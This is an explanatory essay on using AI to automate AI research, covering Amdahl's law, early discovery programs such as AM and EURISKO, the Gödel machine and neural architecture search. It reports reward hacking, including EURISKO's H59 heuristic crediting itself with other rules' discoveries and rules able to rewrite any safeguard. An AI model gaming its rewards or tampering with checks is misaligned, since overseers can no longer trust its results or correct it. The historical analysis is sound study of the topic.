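# Automating AI research with AI systems, and why the early stages are hard

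## What it means for AI to help build AI

AI R&D automation means using AI systems to do work that people used to do in researching and building AI systems. In 1964, the early computer scientist I. J. Good wrote that the first machine smarter than people would bring on an "intelligence explosion", because it could design machines better than itself. Automation ranges from bootstrapping, in which people use each generation of a tool to help build a better one, to full recursive self-improvement (RSI), in which an AI system designs and builds its own more capable successor.

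The leading AI companies already use their best models to help make better ones. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) reports this as a key finding of a July 2025 workshop held by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. Observers disagree about what the practice amounts to. Some see the start of Good's feedback loop, while others see another advance in software tools, comparable to the move from machine code to modern programming languages.

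People have tried to start this loop since the 1960s, with little benefit for most of that time. Part of the reason is arithmetic, but it only makes sense once you know what the work involves.

### How a model is made

Today's general AI systems are built around a language model, a neural network trained to predict text. A neural network consists of layers of simple connected units, and each connection has a weight, a number that sets its strength. A long computation called the training run goes through examples and adjusts the weights when the network gets something wrong. Compute is the processing power used for training and for running experiments.

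The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than 100 independent experts, sets out the stages of building an AI system. Developers first collect an immense number of examples from across the internet and filter out duplicates and harmful material. The next stage, pre-training, is the largest computation and takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Developers then refine the model in post-training. One method is reinforcement learning, in which the system attempts a task, receives a score (the reward), and is trained to favour the actions that led to high scores. For code, the score may simply be whether it passes its tests. Sometimes a system gets a high score in a way that defeats the purpose of the task, for instance by tampering with the tests, which researchers call reward hacking. Developers alternate between post-training and testing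 until the model meets their specifications. Building a leading system from scratch now costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

Testing every idea at full size would be too expensive, so researchers begin with small models. To test a different mix of data, for example, a researcher writes the code, trains one small model on the current mix and another on the new one, and compares them. If the new mix does better and keeps its advantage at larger sizes, it may go into the next big run. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) lists the steps between an idea and a core training run: designing the improvement, writing tests to judge it, building the infrastructure to try it at scale, catching bugs and unsafe behaviour during training, and integrating successful changes. A failure at any of these steps can hold up everything else.

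Laboratories often spend a large part of their compute on experiments, according to *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026). They hope to make algorithmic progress, meaning better methods that yield more capability from the same compute. Some companies track this progress by measuring how much compute a model needs to reach a fixed level of error in training, and how fast that amount falls.

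A trained model on its own only turns text into more text. To let it act, developers wrap it in a program called a scaffold (or harness), which supplies tools, memory and instructions. The model and scaffold together form an agent, which works in steps, running code, using tools and reacting to the results. This matters for research because an agent can run experiments that a model alone could only suggest. A common measure of an agent's ability is its time horizon, which is how long a skilled human would need for tasks that the agent completes 50% of the time.

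### The six phases of the work

Economists who study automation usually break a job into tasks and ask which of them a machine can do. For the United States they rely on O\*NET, a database that describes about 1,000 occupations. Its entry for computer researchers is too vague to be much use here; the first task listed is to analyse problems and develop solutions "involving computer hardware and software". *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), by the research organisation Epoch AI, gives a more detailed list of over sixty tasks, collected from the work of frontier laboratories and grouped into six phases.

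| Phase | What it covers | An example |
|---|---|---|
| Decide | What to work on, what to continue, where to put resources | Choosing whether to scale up a new post-training recipe |
| Design | Research ideas and engineering specifications | Planning an experiment on whether a change in the data helps |
| Build | Code and datasets | Writing the code for that experiment |
| Run | Training and test runs, hardware, serving models to users | Watching a training run, catching a fault and restoring the run |
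| Analyse | Experiments, models, deployment, outside work | Working out why a model scored poorly on a test |
| Communicate | Findings, feedback, status, decisions | Writing a memo on the main results |

The boundaries of AI R&D are somewhat loose. Toner and colleagues include the design of better chips to the extent that it improves AI, while *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) explicitly includes research on safety and security. Epoch AI also warns that its list describes how people work now. AI systems with other ways of passing on results, for example, might never need to write a memo.

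The phases also take unequal amounts of time. In Epoch AI's *Interviewing AI researchers on automation of AI R&D*, from 2024, researchers described their work as a loop of hypothesis, experiment and result, in which hypotheses come quickly and implementation is slow. They considered both crucial. Most of the hours therefore go into building and running things, and far fewer go into the judgements that determine whether that work was worthwhile. The ability to judge which questions, experiments and results deserve pursuit is usually called research taste. Agents have so far done little of this part. When OpenAI sorted its own agents' output by Epoch AI's phases, high-level planning made up a minimal fraction.

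### From assistant to successor

AI can take part in these phases to very different degrees. The lowest is assistance, where a person does the work and AI helps with parts of it. *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026 by Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, describes how the company's staff used early chatbots to generate snippets of code, which they then copied into a text editor.

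A person can go further and delegate a whole task to an agent. The task may be narrow, such as fixing a broken button, or it may be a goal with no specified method, such as finding out why a network slows down under heavy load.

In the closed loop, or full recursive self-improvement, the AI system also chooses the tasks, deciding what is worth building next. It builds its own successor, which can then do the same.

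Epoch AI rates each task in its list on a scale from 0 to 5 that helps distinguish these. At 0, AI adds nothing. Ratings of 1 to 3 represent increasing levels of assistance, with a person still making the decisions and combining the pieces. At 4, AI completes most of the task from a high-level request while a person supervises and approves, and at 5 it needs little or no human involvement. The scale has no separate rating for the closed loop, which would need a 5 on every task the work still requires, including the ones under "decide".

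The leading laboratories have reached the stage of delegating research tasks to AI systems. In September 2026 OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People at OpenAI still set the priorities, judge which results to pursue and decide whether to scale a system up. Anthropic also found that the largest remaining gap was in choosing goals, and wrote that recursive self-improvement had not arrived and was not inevitable. As long as people make these decisions, each cycle of using AI to improve AI will include time for human work.

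### Amdahl's law

How much those remaining hours matter follows from a rule in computer engineering. Amdahl's law holds that the part of a process left at its old speed caps the speed-up of the whole. Gene Amdahl (1967), then at IBM, used the argument against machines that combine many processors. About 40% of the instructions in ordinary computing jobs were housekeeping that had to run in sequence. Even if engineers cut that share to half or somewhat less, Amdahl reasoned, the whole could never run more than five to seven times faster, however many processors shared the rest. The original paper has no equations, but the rule is now usually written as

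S = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

where p is the share of the work, measured in time, that gets faster, s is how many times faster it gets, and S is the speed-up of the whole.

If a research project lasts 100 days and 30 of them are spent on coding, an AI system that codes ten times faster cuts those 30 days to 3. The other 70 days are unchanged, so the project takes 73 days, a speed-up of 100/73, or 1.37. Even if coding took no time, the project would still take 70 days, a speed-up of 1.43. If AI instead speeds up 90% of the work tenfold, those 90 days shrink to 9 and the project takes 19 days, a speed-up of 5.3.

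| Share of the work that AI speeds up | Overall speed-up if that share goes 10 times faster | Overall speed-up if it takes no time at all |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1.37 | 1.43 |
| 50% | 1.8 | 2 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 10 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 100 |

AI progress can form a loop in which each generation of models helps build the next. If each generation takes a year of the work in the first row, the tenfold coding assistant cuts that to a little under nine months. If the next generation is better only at coding, even a perfect coder would save just eleven more days. To shorten the time much more, AI systems would have to take on other kinds of work.

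The same formula gives much larger speedups near full automation. Each further tenth of the work that AI takes over at ten times the speed saves nine days of the original hundred. Going from 30% to 40% shortens the project from 73 days to 64, which hardly anyone would notice, while going from 90% to 100% shortens it from 19 days to 10, which nearly doubles the pace. With much faster AI, the last steps matter even more, as the right-hand column shows. Years of small returns are therefore compatible with rapid gains later, and by themselves are weak evidence about whether such gains will come.

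That depends on whether the slow steps can be sped up. Some participants in the workshop that Toner and colleagues describe expected faster progress to overcome each bottleneck in turn. Others thought the tasks AI handles now are unusually easy to define and score, so quick success with them only means reaching the next bottleneck sooner. Growth models of the loop have an answer built in; in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), for example, the share of tasks that only people can do shrinks as AI improves. A comment in the online thread *Couldn’t the Amdahl’s Law argument work in the opposite direction* points out that excellent choices of experiment could partly compensate for steps that stay slow, though its author still thinks the slowest step can hold back the whole process.

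### When the mix of work changes

Amdahl's law assumes that a project keeps the same proportions of coding and other work when it is sped up. Gustafson (1988), in *Reevaluating Amdahl's Law*, objected that people seldom use a faster machine just to do the same work in less time. Gustafson's team at Sandia National Laboratories had three programs in which 0.4 to 0.8% of the work had to be done sequentially. On 1,024 processors, Amdahl's formula limits their speed-up to roughly 110 to 200 times. The team reported speed-ups of more than 1,000 times, which it achieved by making the problems larger as it added processors. A finer grid or more time steps mostly adds work that processors can share.

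When AI makes code easier to produce, engineers can take on work they would otherwise have skipped. In April 2026 Claude produced more than 800 fixes for a class of errors at Anthropic, and the engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years for them. But the work would not have happened without AI, so it would be wrong to count the four years as time saved. Epoch AI has estimated how long contributions to OpenAI's public Codex repository would have taken without AI. It treats those estimates as an upper bound, since engineers without AI would have built less or built differently.

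What the extra work is worth depends on how well it can stand in for the slow kind. A researcher who is unsure which of ten variants of an idea is best can think it through, or can have an agent code all ten and test them. Thomas Kwa, in a July 2026 note for the evaluation organisation METR (2026), modelled this trade as a formula for uplift, which is how many times more a person produces with AI than without it:

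U = [β·g^(σ−1) + (1 − β)]^(1/(σ−1))

Here β is the share of time that coding took before AI, g is how many times faster coding has become, and σ measures how readily coding can replace other work. The formula assumes that researchers divide their time optimally. If σ is 0, coding can't replace any other work, and the formula reduces to Amdahl's law. For the project above, where coding took 30% of the time and became ten times faster, that again gives a speedup of 1.37. A σ of 0.5 gives 1.58, a value close to 1 gives 2.0, and a value of 2 gives 3.7. The speedup nearly triples over this range, and nobody has determined σ precisely for AI research. Kwa tests a range of values, and others at METR disagree with the modelling assumptions.

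There is reason to doubt the higher values. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026), which applies Amdahl's formula to AI-assisted work in general, accepts Gustafson's point only for routine problems. Agents let people get through more of those in the same time, but the novel part of a task still requires human thought.

The mix of work can also shift against automation. In what Toner and colleagues call the expanding-pie model, as AI takes over some activities, researchers keep finding that further progress needs new kinds of contribution that AI cannot yet make. The share p then stops rising no matter how many of the old tasks agents take over, and people stay central even if the field moves very fast. Existing human duties can also grow. At Anthropic, human review of code became a bottleneck once agents were producing most of the code.

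## Programming assistants and discovery programs, 1960s to 1980s

In October 1962 Douglas Engelbart, an engineer at the Stanford Research Institute, completed *Augmenting Human Intellect*, a report for the US Air Force on how to make people better at solving complicated problems. He treated a person and that person's tools, concepts and methods as a single system that engineers could redesign as a whole (Engelbart, 1962). His plan was an early form of bootstrapping, with a person involved in every cycle, since the people building the tools would use them in their own work. The Doug Engelbart Institute still presents this strategy as a main result of the study.

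I. J. Good argued that machines could take over from people the work of designing better machines, and that this would lead to an intelligence explosion. Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* grew out of talks in 1962 and 1963, was finished in May 1964 and was published in 1965. It defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Since designing machines is one of those activities, Good reasoned that such a machine could design even better ones.

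The argument is close to being true by definition, because it assumes a machine that already does everything better than people. In terms of Amdahl's law, 100% of the work is automated from the start. The explosion follows "unquestionably", as Good put it, only if the difficulty of finding improvements also doesn't grow faster than the designers' ability. Most of the paper is about the separate question of how to build the first such machine, with long sections on how a machine might represent meaning using groups of neurons that fire together.

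Two decades later Ray Solomonoff, who had worked on machine learning since the 1950s, turned the loop into a small mathematical model. Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, imagined machines joining the community of computer scientists. Let c be the size of that community, people and machines together, with c = 1 at the start. Let x be the computing power that a dollar buys, also 1 at the start, and R the yearly spending on machine researchers. Then

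dc/dt = R·x

which only means that the community grows by as many machine researchers as the money buys. In the second equation, computing gets cheaper at a rate proportional to the number of researchers:

d(ln x)/dt = A·c

Solomonoff set A to (ln 2)/4, about 0.173, so that the human community alone would double the computing power per dollar every four years, roughly the pace of the time. Dividing the second equation by the first shows that x grows with the square of c, and substituting that back gives

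dc/dt = A(c² − 1)/2 + R

This quantity grows in proportion to its square, so it reaches infinity after a fixed number of years, whereas a quantity that grows in proportion to its own size grows exponentially and is still finite at any date. If R is 1, meaning that a year's spending at starting prices buys machines equal to the whole human community, reaching infinity takes a little over four and a half years. With a tenth of that spending it takes about eleven years, and with a hundredth it takes a little over 21, less than five times the wait at full spending.

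Solomonoff did not believe in the infinity. In science, such a result usually means that the equations stop holding near it, and the doubtful assumption here was that computing would keep getting cheaper. He still thought it very likely that the community would grow a hundredfold within eleven years. The infinity depends heavily on the second equation, which assumes that twice as many researchers always make twice the progress. If each doubling of computing power per dollar instead took twice as much research as the one before, the infinity would disappear, leaving ordinary exponential growth.

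The model's other weakness is that it begins when machines can already stand in for computer scientists. Solomonoff thought someone would first need a general theory of problem solving, which might take anywhere from one to 50 years. Solomonoff called this the most critical bottleneck, but the model has no equation for it. The programs that people built in these decades all belong to that earlier stage.

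### Two assistants and their libraries

The Programmer's Apprentice, a project at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), started from a December 1974 proposal, *Understanding LISP Programs* (Rich and Shrobe, 1974). Rich and Shrobe wanted to relate a program's code, its comments and the programmer's intentions to a shared store of programming techniques. Their planned prototype would answer questions about simple programs in Lisp, the usual language of AI research, and find bugs in them. Other groups had tried to make computers write whole programs from a description, and found that programming was much harder than they had imagined. The MIT group set a more modest goal. *The Programmer's Apprentice* (Waters, 1982) describes a division of labour in which the programmer does the hard parts of design and coding, and the apprentice helps where it can.

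The Programmer's Apprentice relied on the fact that programmers reuse familiar patterns, which its researchers called clichés. A cliché for printing a report might have fixed parts, such as a heading, a loop over the records and a closing total, and gaps for the programmer to fill, such as which records to use and what to print about each. In the project's editor, KBEmacs, the programmer gave commands that named clichés and filled their gaps, and the editor produced the code. KBEmacs represented a program as a plan diagram, a chart of which operations follow which and where data passes between them. Code fragments that look different can have the same diagram, so the editor could work with what a fragment did and depended less on how someone had typed it.

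The commands could be up to ten times shorter than the program they produced, and KBEmacs could handle programs of realistic size in Lisp and in Ada, a language for large engineering projects. But Waters acknowledged in *The Programmer's Apprentice: A Session with KBEmacs* (1985) that KBEmacs was neither fast nor robust enough. One cause was that it constantly converted between the program's text and its plan diagram. Waters (1991) compared KBEmacs with two less powerful editors, also based on clichés, to see how much power was worth giving up for simplicity.

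A faster computer would have fixed only some of this. KBEmacs could help only with patterns that someone had put in its library, and it had no good way of adding more from existing programs. In 2015, *Towards a Programmers Apprentice Again* still listed recognizing these patterns, or clichés, in existing code as a challenge, along with understanding the sketches and everyday language that programmers use with each other. The paper also credits the project with showing that routine software consists largely of recurring patterns. That finding also marks the limit of the method, because a new idea for an AI system is by definition not yet in the library.

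MOLGEN, a set of assistant programs at Stanford University, planned laboratory experiments in molecular genetics. The program in *Planning with Constraints* (Stefik, 1980) planned in abstract steps first and filled in the details later, so that it did not have to consider thousands of specific techniques at once. To produce a culture of bacteria that all carry a certain gene, for example, the outline might be to join the gene to a carrier molecule, put the carrier into bacteria, and separate out the bacteria that took it up. An antibiotic can kill the others if the carrier makes bacteria resistant and they have no resistance of their own. MOLGEN recorded such conditions as constraints, passed them to the steps they affected, and chose a bacterium, a carrier and an antibiotic only after the constraints had narrowed the options. A further layer of the program chose which planning step to take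 next.

The method of passing constraints around was general, but people had to enter knowledge of the enzymes, organisms and procedures by hand, and none of that knowledge would have helped with a different science. MOLGEN also could not find out whether a plan would work. Douglas Lenat, another Stanford computer scientist, considered this a basic obstacle. He wrote in *EURISKO* (1983) that a program to suggest genetics experiments faces the problem of how to evaluate its suggestions, however promising the idea sounds. A human expert at a terminal can tell the program how the outside world would respond, but Lenat thought this was never quite as good as working on a subject that the machine can represent internally.

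### AM and the route to prime numbers

A program can test a mathematical idea by computing examples. Lenat's doctoral thesis, *AM* (1976), described a program for the part of mathematics that comes before proof, in which new concepts are defined and relationships between them are guessed. AM could not prove anything and had no particular problem to solve.

AM began with 115 concepts, most of them about sets and simple set operations, and none about numbers. It stored each concept as a form with about 25 slots for such things as its definition, examples, generalisations and worth. Most slots were blank at first, and AM used about 250 heuristics, or rules of thumb, to fill them. Each heuristic had a condition and an action. Work on a slot sometimes produced a promising new concept, and AM then created a form for it, with more blank slots to fill.

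AM soon had far more blanks than it could work on, so it kept an agenda, a ranked list of tasks such as "fill in examples of primes". A rule that proposed a task had to attach a reason for it, and AM combined the reasons into a rating. AM repeatedly took the top task and ran the rules relevant to it, which could fill in blanks, create concepts or add further tasks. Tasks with better reasons also got more time and memory, and tasks similar to the last one got a bonus, which kept the program on one subject for a while.

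AM's route to the prime numbers started with the equality of sets. AM looked for examples of equal sets and found very few. It had a rule that if a concept has hardly any examples, a slightly less restrictive version might be more interesting. AM then created looser relations, including one that holds whenever two collections have the same length. It had a built-in operation, called Canonize, which converts objects to a standard form so that any two objects related in a given way become identical. When the relation is having the same length, Canonize keeps only the length of each collection. Three apples and three chairs both become three identical marks, which can serve as the number 3.

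AM went on to operations on these numbers, including multiplication. Another of its rules was to look at the inverse of an interesting function. Multiplication turns factors into a product, and its inverse turns a number back into the factors that could have produced it. That gave AM the function that lists a number's divisors; for 12 these are 1, 2, 3, 4, 6 and 12. A further rule was to collect the inputs that give extreme outputs, when a function's outputs can be ordered. If divisor lists are ordered by length, the number 1 has the shortest, with one entry, and the primes (2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and so on) have the next shortest, with two.

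AM's entry for primes gave their origin as the numbers with exactly two divisors, and their worth as 800 out of 1,000. It also recorded conjectures about them, including that every number has a unique prime factorisation. Numbers with more divisors than any smaller number are at the other extreme. They were new to Lenat, who worked out a small theory of them and later learned that the mathematician Srinivasa Ramanujan had already proposed the concept.

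Lenat (1979) reports in *AM article for AI Handbook* that AM defined about 300 concepts in a couple of hours, around half of them well known in mathematics. On its own it found nothing new to mathematicians. The ranking of tasks seems to have mattered a good deal. When Lenat had the program alternate between its top-ranked task and a random one, its speed only halved, but it no longer looked like a rational researcher to a person watching. Much of the evidence about AM relied on this loose standard. In another test Lenat added a couple of dozen concepts from plane geometry, and AM was almost as productive there as with sets.

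Progress then slowed when AM reached number theory, because its rules were about sets, functions and concepts in general, and none were suited to numbers. Lenat decided that AM needed to discover new heuristics as it worked, and at first he assumed this ability would be fairly easy to add. He reasoned that if heuristics were just another subject, like sets, the same program could explore them.

### EURISKO, a program that rewrote its rules

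Lenat spent six years turning this idea into EURISKO. The program treated a heuristic as a concept like any other, with its own form, a worth, and a record of past performance, and other heuristics could act on it. EURISKO could therefore improve the heuristics it used to make improvements, which is a small version of the loop Good described.

For example, a heuristic called H12 had succeeded many times, and another heuristic was to generalise anything successful. EURISKO therefore copied H12 and changed an "and" in the copy's condition to "or". It considered the copy much more often than H12, but the copy wasn't useful any more often. EURISKO deleted the copy and wrote several new rules, each of which would have prevented the mistake. Most were too sweeping, so EURISKO followed each rule only some of the time and kept count of the results. A rule against replacing "and" with "or" in a heuristic's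 condition eventually became permanent.

For years most such attempts failed. A heuristic's condition or action was a single block of Lisp code, on average about 60 lines long and sometimes over a page, and a small change to it nearly always produced rubbish. Lenat gradually split the blocks among dozens of specialised slots, for example one for what to print at the end, until the average piece of code was three lines long. After that, changes often produced something meaningful. But testing a new rule still took about ten times as much work as testing an ordinary concept, because the program might have to use the rule to create and test a dozen concepts to determine whether the rule was any good.

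EURISKO could also change parts of its own code, with poor results. Lenat had described the main control loop in a form the program could modify, and its modifications always introduced bugs. In another experiment, EURISKO found that one of Lisp's two tests for equality was a stricter and faster version of the other, and began swapping them in its own functions, where Lenat had chosen between them with some care. Most of the swaps were useless or broke something, though a few were improvements. Lenat compared large programs to an unstable equilibrium of thousands of parts, which almost any random push will upset.

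EURISKO's best-known success was in the Traveller fleet tournament, a game in which each player spends an imaginary trillion credits on a fleet of spaceships and then fights the other fleets. The rules fill more than a hundred pages, and the design of the fleet usually decides the battle, so most of the work can be done beforehand in simulation. Lenat entered 146 concepts by hand, covering subjects such as weapons, armour and damage, along with a conventional starting fleet of twenty large ships. The program varied the design, simulated battles of two to thirty minutes each, and turned the differences between winners and losers into new design rules. This took 1,300 hours on Xerox computers.

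The fleet EURISKO arrived at had 96 ships, most of them slow and heavily armoured, with many small weapons. Nearly everyone else brought about twenty big ships with one huge gun each. In a typical first exchange of fire, EURISKO's side lost 15 ships and the enemy lost 5, but after four exchanges EURISKO would have 46 ships left and the enemy one. The fleet won the national tournament in July 1981. The organisers then changed the rules so that most of its unusual features no longer helped, and EURISKO won again in 1982 with a fleet of very fast ships that had no armour.

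These wins were real, but we can learn little from them about warfare or about discovery in general, because EURISKO mostly found loopholes in the rules. For example, a hit on a ship's crew reduced it to the next lower power of ten, such as from 370 to 100. EURISKO designed ships that needed 99 people and gave them 101, so the first hit left 100, which was still enough. Its lack of common sense was an advantage, because human designers brought ideas from real navies that the rules did not reward.

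EURISKO won the tournament with Lenat's help. Every morning Lenat went through the night's results, deleted heuristics that seemed invalid and rewarded those that seemed good. He gave himself about 60% of the credit for the victory and EURISKO 40%, and added that neither could have won without the other. The program produced the designs, while Lenat caught errors that would otherwise have wasted a great deal of computer time. His contribution did not depend on skill at the game. The Alicia Patterson Foundation's *Eurisko the Computer with a Mind of Its Own* quotes him as saying that the tournament was the first time he had ever played.

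A different sort of loophole turned up inside EURISKO itself. An early heuristic of its own making, H59, quickly rose to almost the highest worth possible, 999. Lenat was excited and could not at first see what was so good about it. It turned out that whenever the program made a valuable new conjecture, H59 added its own name to the list of discoverers. EURISKO raised the worth of rules that led to discoveries, so H59 collected credit for other rules' work. This is an early case of what researchers now call reward hacking. Safeguards were hard to add, since the rules had access to all of EURISKO's code, including any safeguard Lenat might write. In the end Lenat put a small part of the code where the rest of the system could not change it. (The Gödel machine, a later design, requires a proof that a change is beneficial before the program makes it.)

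One of EURISKO's experiments produced another heuristic, which was to remove every heuristic the machine had made. EURISKO happened to remove that one among the first, which ended the problem.

EURISKO's self-improvement is harder to judge than its performance at Traveller. In about 500 hours of work on set theory and number theory, it considered a thousand new concepts and judged 200 of them interesting, and people who later inspected them agreed. These included 11 valuable heuristics and 7 useful new kinds of slot. None of the heuristics was both powerful and specific to the mathematics it was working on. Solomonoff, who considered a machine that could usefully work on its own improvement a critical milestone, wrote in 1985 that Lenat had not yet got EURISKO to devise good heuristics for itself. That is a little harsh, but the program's gains never led to accelerating progress.

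### Why the discoveries ran out

By then other researchers were asking how AM had worked. Ritchie and Hanna (1984) used it as their main example of a wider problem in AI, where people build large, impressive-looking programs without clearly stating the theory behind them. Ritchie and Hanna found AM's performance impressive but its techniques obscure, which left other researchers with little to build on.

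Lenat agreed with their general point and many of the details. The thesis had presented about 240 separate heuristics, but the code contained about 150, some very large, because Lenat had merged rules that worked together. Lenat defended the description of the control loop as accurate but conceded that the thesis had not described the rules in enough detail. A simple loop with short, general rules would be strong evidence that discovery is easy to automate. The evidence is much weaker if a lot of the work happens inside large rules that nobody else can inspect, because the author may have built part of the answer into them. Canonize, the operation that turned "same length" into numbers, raises a similar doubt because it was a very convenient operation to give a program that had no numbers.

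The computer scientist Tom Dietterich made a related complaint. He considered AM's behaviour a success but its method a failure, because no one had followed it up with studies of what caused its successes and failures. At MIT, Ken Haase reimplemented Lenat's work in a program called CYRANO. In *Discovery Systems* (1987), Haase recalled that AM had seemed to bring super-intelligent machines close with amazingly simple methods, and noted that no generation of automated super-mathematicians had appeared. He credited Lenat with trying to explain AM's problems, since researchers left most AI projects of the time alone after a few good examples.

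Lenat and John Seely Brown of Xerox gave the most useful explanation in *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work*, published in 1983 and in a longer version in 1984. They revisited the original diagnosis, that AM had failed for lack of new heuristics, and found a deeper reason that had to do with Lisp.

AM stored the definition of a concept as a short Lisp program that checks whether something is an example of it. The definition of a set of sets, for instance, checks that the thing is a set and that each of its members is a set. Changing "set" to "list" throughout gives the definition of a list of lists, which is also a sensible concept. AM constantly altered or combined small pieces of code in this way, treated the result as the definition of a concept, and then looked for examples of it. Lenat wrote that AM had really been exploring the space of small Lisp programs, and had seemed to explore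 mathematics because the two are so closely related. Lisp comes out of mathematical logic, and many basic mathematical ideas take only a line or two to write in it, so small random changes to these definitions produced something useful surprisingly often.

This also explains why AM slowed down. As it built concepts out of other concepts, their definitions grew from a couple of lines to half a page, and the same small changes stopped producing anything of value. Small changes worked less well on heuristics from the start, because Lisp isn't as close to rules of thumb. Lenat's dozens of slots were in effect a new language, designed to make useful heuristics short. So part of both programs' apparent intelligence came from their notation. John McCarthy had supplied AM's by inventing Lisp, but Lenat had to work out EURISKO's over several years.

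Lenat listed conditions under which a discovery program might succeed. People should not have explored the field much, and the machine must be able to carry out or simulate experiments in it. Good results should be neither too common nor too rare. In EURISKO's work on three-dimensional computer chips, about one in 500 plausible designs was interesting. If it had been one in five, nobody would have needed the program, and at one in a billion the search would have been hopeless with the computers of the 1980s. The simulator also limits what a program can discover. Lenat noted that a program working from a simulation of Newton's physics may recover Newton's laws, but not Einstein's.

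### The knowledge bottleneck and Cyc

Much of the report on EURISKO reads as an argument for better notation, but finding the right notation for a field requires understanding the field, and in nearly every case a person supplied that understanding. Lenat had supplied the 146 concepts for the fleet game. For the chip designs, a Stanford professor, James Gibbons, told the team that the program was working at too low a level of detail, and the work went better after they changed the level. EURISKO was also supposed to learn about its users but learned very little, which Lenat attributed to its lack of a deep model of human psychology. AI researchers of the period spoke of a knowledge bottleneck, meaning that a program could do only as much as people had time to tell it. The Programmer's Apprentice and MOLGEN had run into the same problem in a different way.

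A lack of sources for analogy was another part of the problem. People who are stuck in one subject often borrow an idea from another, but EURISKO had very few other subjects to draw on. Lenat wrote that until machines could match the breadth of human insight and sources of metaphor, they would do best in fields that people had hardly touched. Missing knowledge is less of a handicap in such fields. But most research, including most AI research, takes place in fields where people already know a great deal. A program that lacks this knowledge will mostly rediscover things or propose things that cannot work.

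Lenat concluded that a program needs to know a great deal before it can learn much by itself, because new knowledge usually comes from small steps beyond what one already knows. In 1984 he left Stanford for MCC, a research consortium in Texas, and began a project called Cyc. Its staff would write by hand, in a logical language that a computer can reason with, the knowledge that people take for granted, such as that a person can't be in two places at once. Once Cyc knew enough, it was supposed to read and learn the rest with much less help from people.

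EURISKO's record is consistent with this conclusion but does not quite establish it, because Lenat never had a version with broad knowledge to compare with the original. The difficulty with Lisp also suggests that more knowledge in an unsuitable form would not have helped much. Solomonoff looked at the same programs and thought the field had too little general theory. He complained that the commercial success of programs full of expert knowledge was drawing bright students away from it. Cyc was a serious and expensive attempt to test Lenat's answer, and decades later its staff were still entering knowledge by hand.

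## Automatic search for better learning systems, 2003 to 2026

EURISKO could change its own rules, but the only way to find out whether a change helped was to run with it for a while. In 2003 Jürgen Schmidhuber, an AI researcher at the Swiss institute IDSIA, proposed a program that would prove a change useful before making it. The program, described in *Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003), could rewrite any part of its own code, including the part that does the rewriting. Nobody has built a practical version. Nearly all the systems people built over the next two decades use tests instead of proofs. They differ mainly in what the search may change and how much computation each test takes.

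### The Gödel machine

The machine starts with two programs. One is an ordinary problem solver, which acts in the world and collects rewards, and the other searches for proofs. The proof searcher works from axioms, statements that the designer writes down as true. They cover how the hardware behaves, what each operation costs, what the designer knows about the environment, and the machine's own starting code. They also define the machine's goal, or utility, for instance as the total reward it can expect from now until the end of its life:

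u = E[r(t) + r(t+1) + … + r(T)]

Here r(t) is the reward at step t, T is the last step, and E is the average over the ways the environment might respond. The searcher keeps producing pairs, each consisting of a possible rewrite and an attempted proof, until a proof establishes that

u(make this rewrite now) > u(keep the present code)

and the machine then makes the rewrite.

Keeping the present code includes continuing to search, so the right-hand side already counts every better rewrite the machine might find later. Schmidhuber used this to prove that a rewrite that passes is better than waiting, provided the axioms don't contradict each other. A rewrite therefore can't pass if its small gain rules out a larger one. The machine may even change its utility function, but only after proving that the change is good according to the old one. This is a much stronger safeguard than anything in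 EURISKO, but it protects only the goal that the designer wrote down, even if that goal was badly chosen.

Finding the first proof is the hard part. Schmidhuber's searcher tries every program that could write a proof, and gives each a share of the running time that depends on its length. If a program consists of l instructions, each from a set of K, its share can be 1/K^l. Suppose the program that writes the needed proof has 30 instructions from a set of ten. Its share is one in 10³⁰, so the machine takes about 10³⁰ steps for every step that program needs. A computer that performs 10¹⁸ operations a second would take about 30,000 years to run each step of the program. Schmidhuber's theorem that the search time grows at the best possible rate still holds, because it ignores constant factors, and 10³⁰ is a constant. The machine could replace its searcher with a faster one, but it would first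 have to use the slow searcher to find a proof that justifies the change. Schmidhuber left open which theorems a designer should supply at the start to save the machine this work, which is the same problem as the knowledge bottleneck of the 1980s.

Faster computers would not be enough, because for most changes to an AI system nobody can write axioms from which to prove that the change helps. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of adding a tool to an agent that writes code. The effect of a tool for running tests depends on how the underlying model was trained, and a tool that helps in one set-up may confuse the agent in another. Proving that the tool helps would require predicting how a network with billions of weights behaves on new tasks.

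The Gödel machine is also limited in principle. Kurt Gödel showed in 1931 that any consistent set of axioms strong enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable, so the machine must ignore any improvement whose value can't be proved. Schmidhuber replied that where no proof exists, "humans cannot do much either". But people often improve AI systems without proving anything, by trying a change on some examples and accepting the risk of being wrong.

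### Searching for network designs

In 2016 Barret Zoph and Quoc Le, then at Google, automated this trial and error for one part of a researcher's job: choosing a network's architecture, meaning its layers and how they connect. Their method, from *Neural Architecture Search with Reinforcement Learning*, uses one network to design others. This controller writes out a design as a series of choices, such as how many pattern detectors a layer has, how large they are, and which earlier layers feed into it. A computer then builds the network, trains it from scratch on small photographs, and measures its accuracy on photographs kept out of training. The accuracy determines the controller's reward, R. After a batch of designs, the program adjusts the controller's weights θ in the direction

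Σ (R − b) · ∇ log P(design)

where P(design) is the probability that the controller would write that design, the symbol ∇ marks the direction in which θ must move to raise it, and b is a running average of recent rewards. A design that beats the average becomes more likely, and one that falls short becomes less likely.

The controller learns from only one number per training run, so it needs many runs. Zoph and Le used about 800 graphics processors (GPUs) at once and trained about 12,800 designs. They then added more pattern detectors to each layer of the best design, which misclassified 3.65% of the test photographs, about a tenth of a percentage point lower than the error rate of the best comparable network that people had designed.

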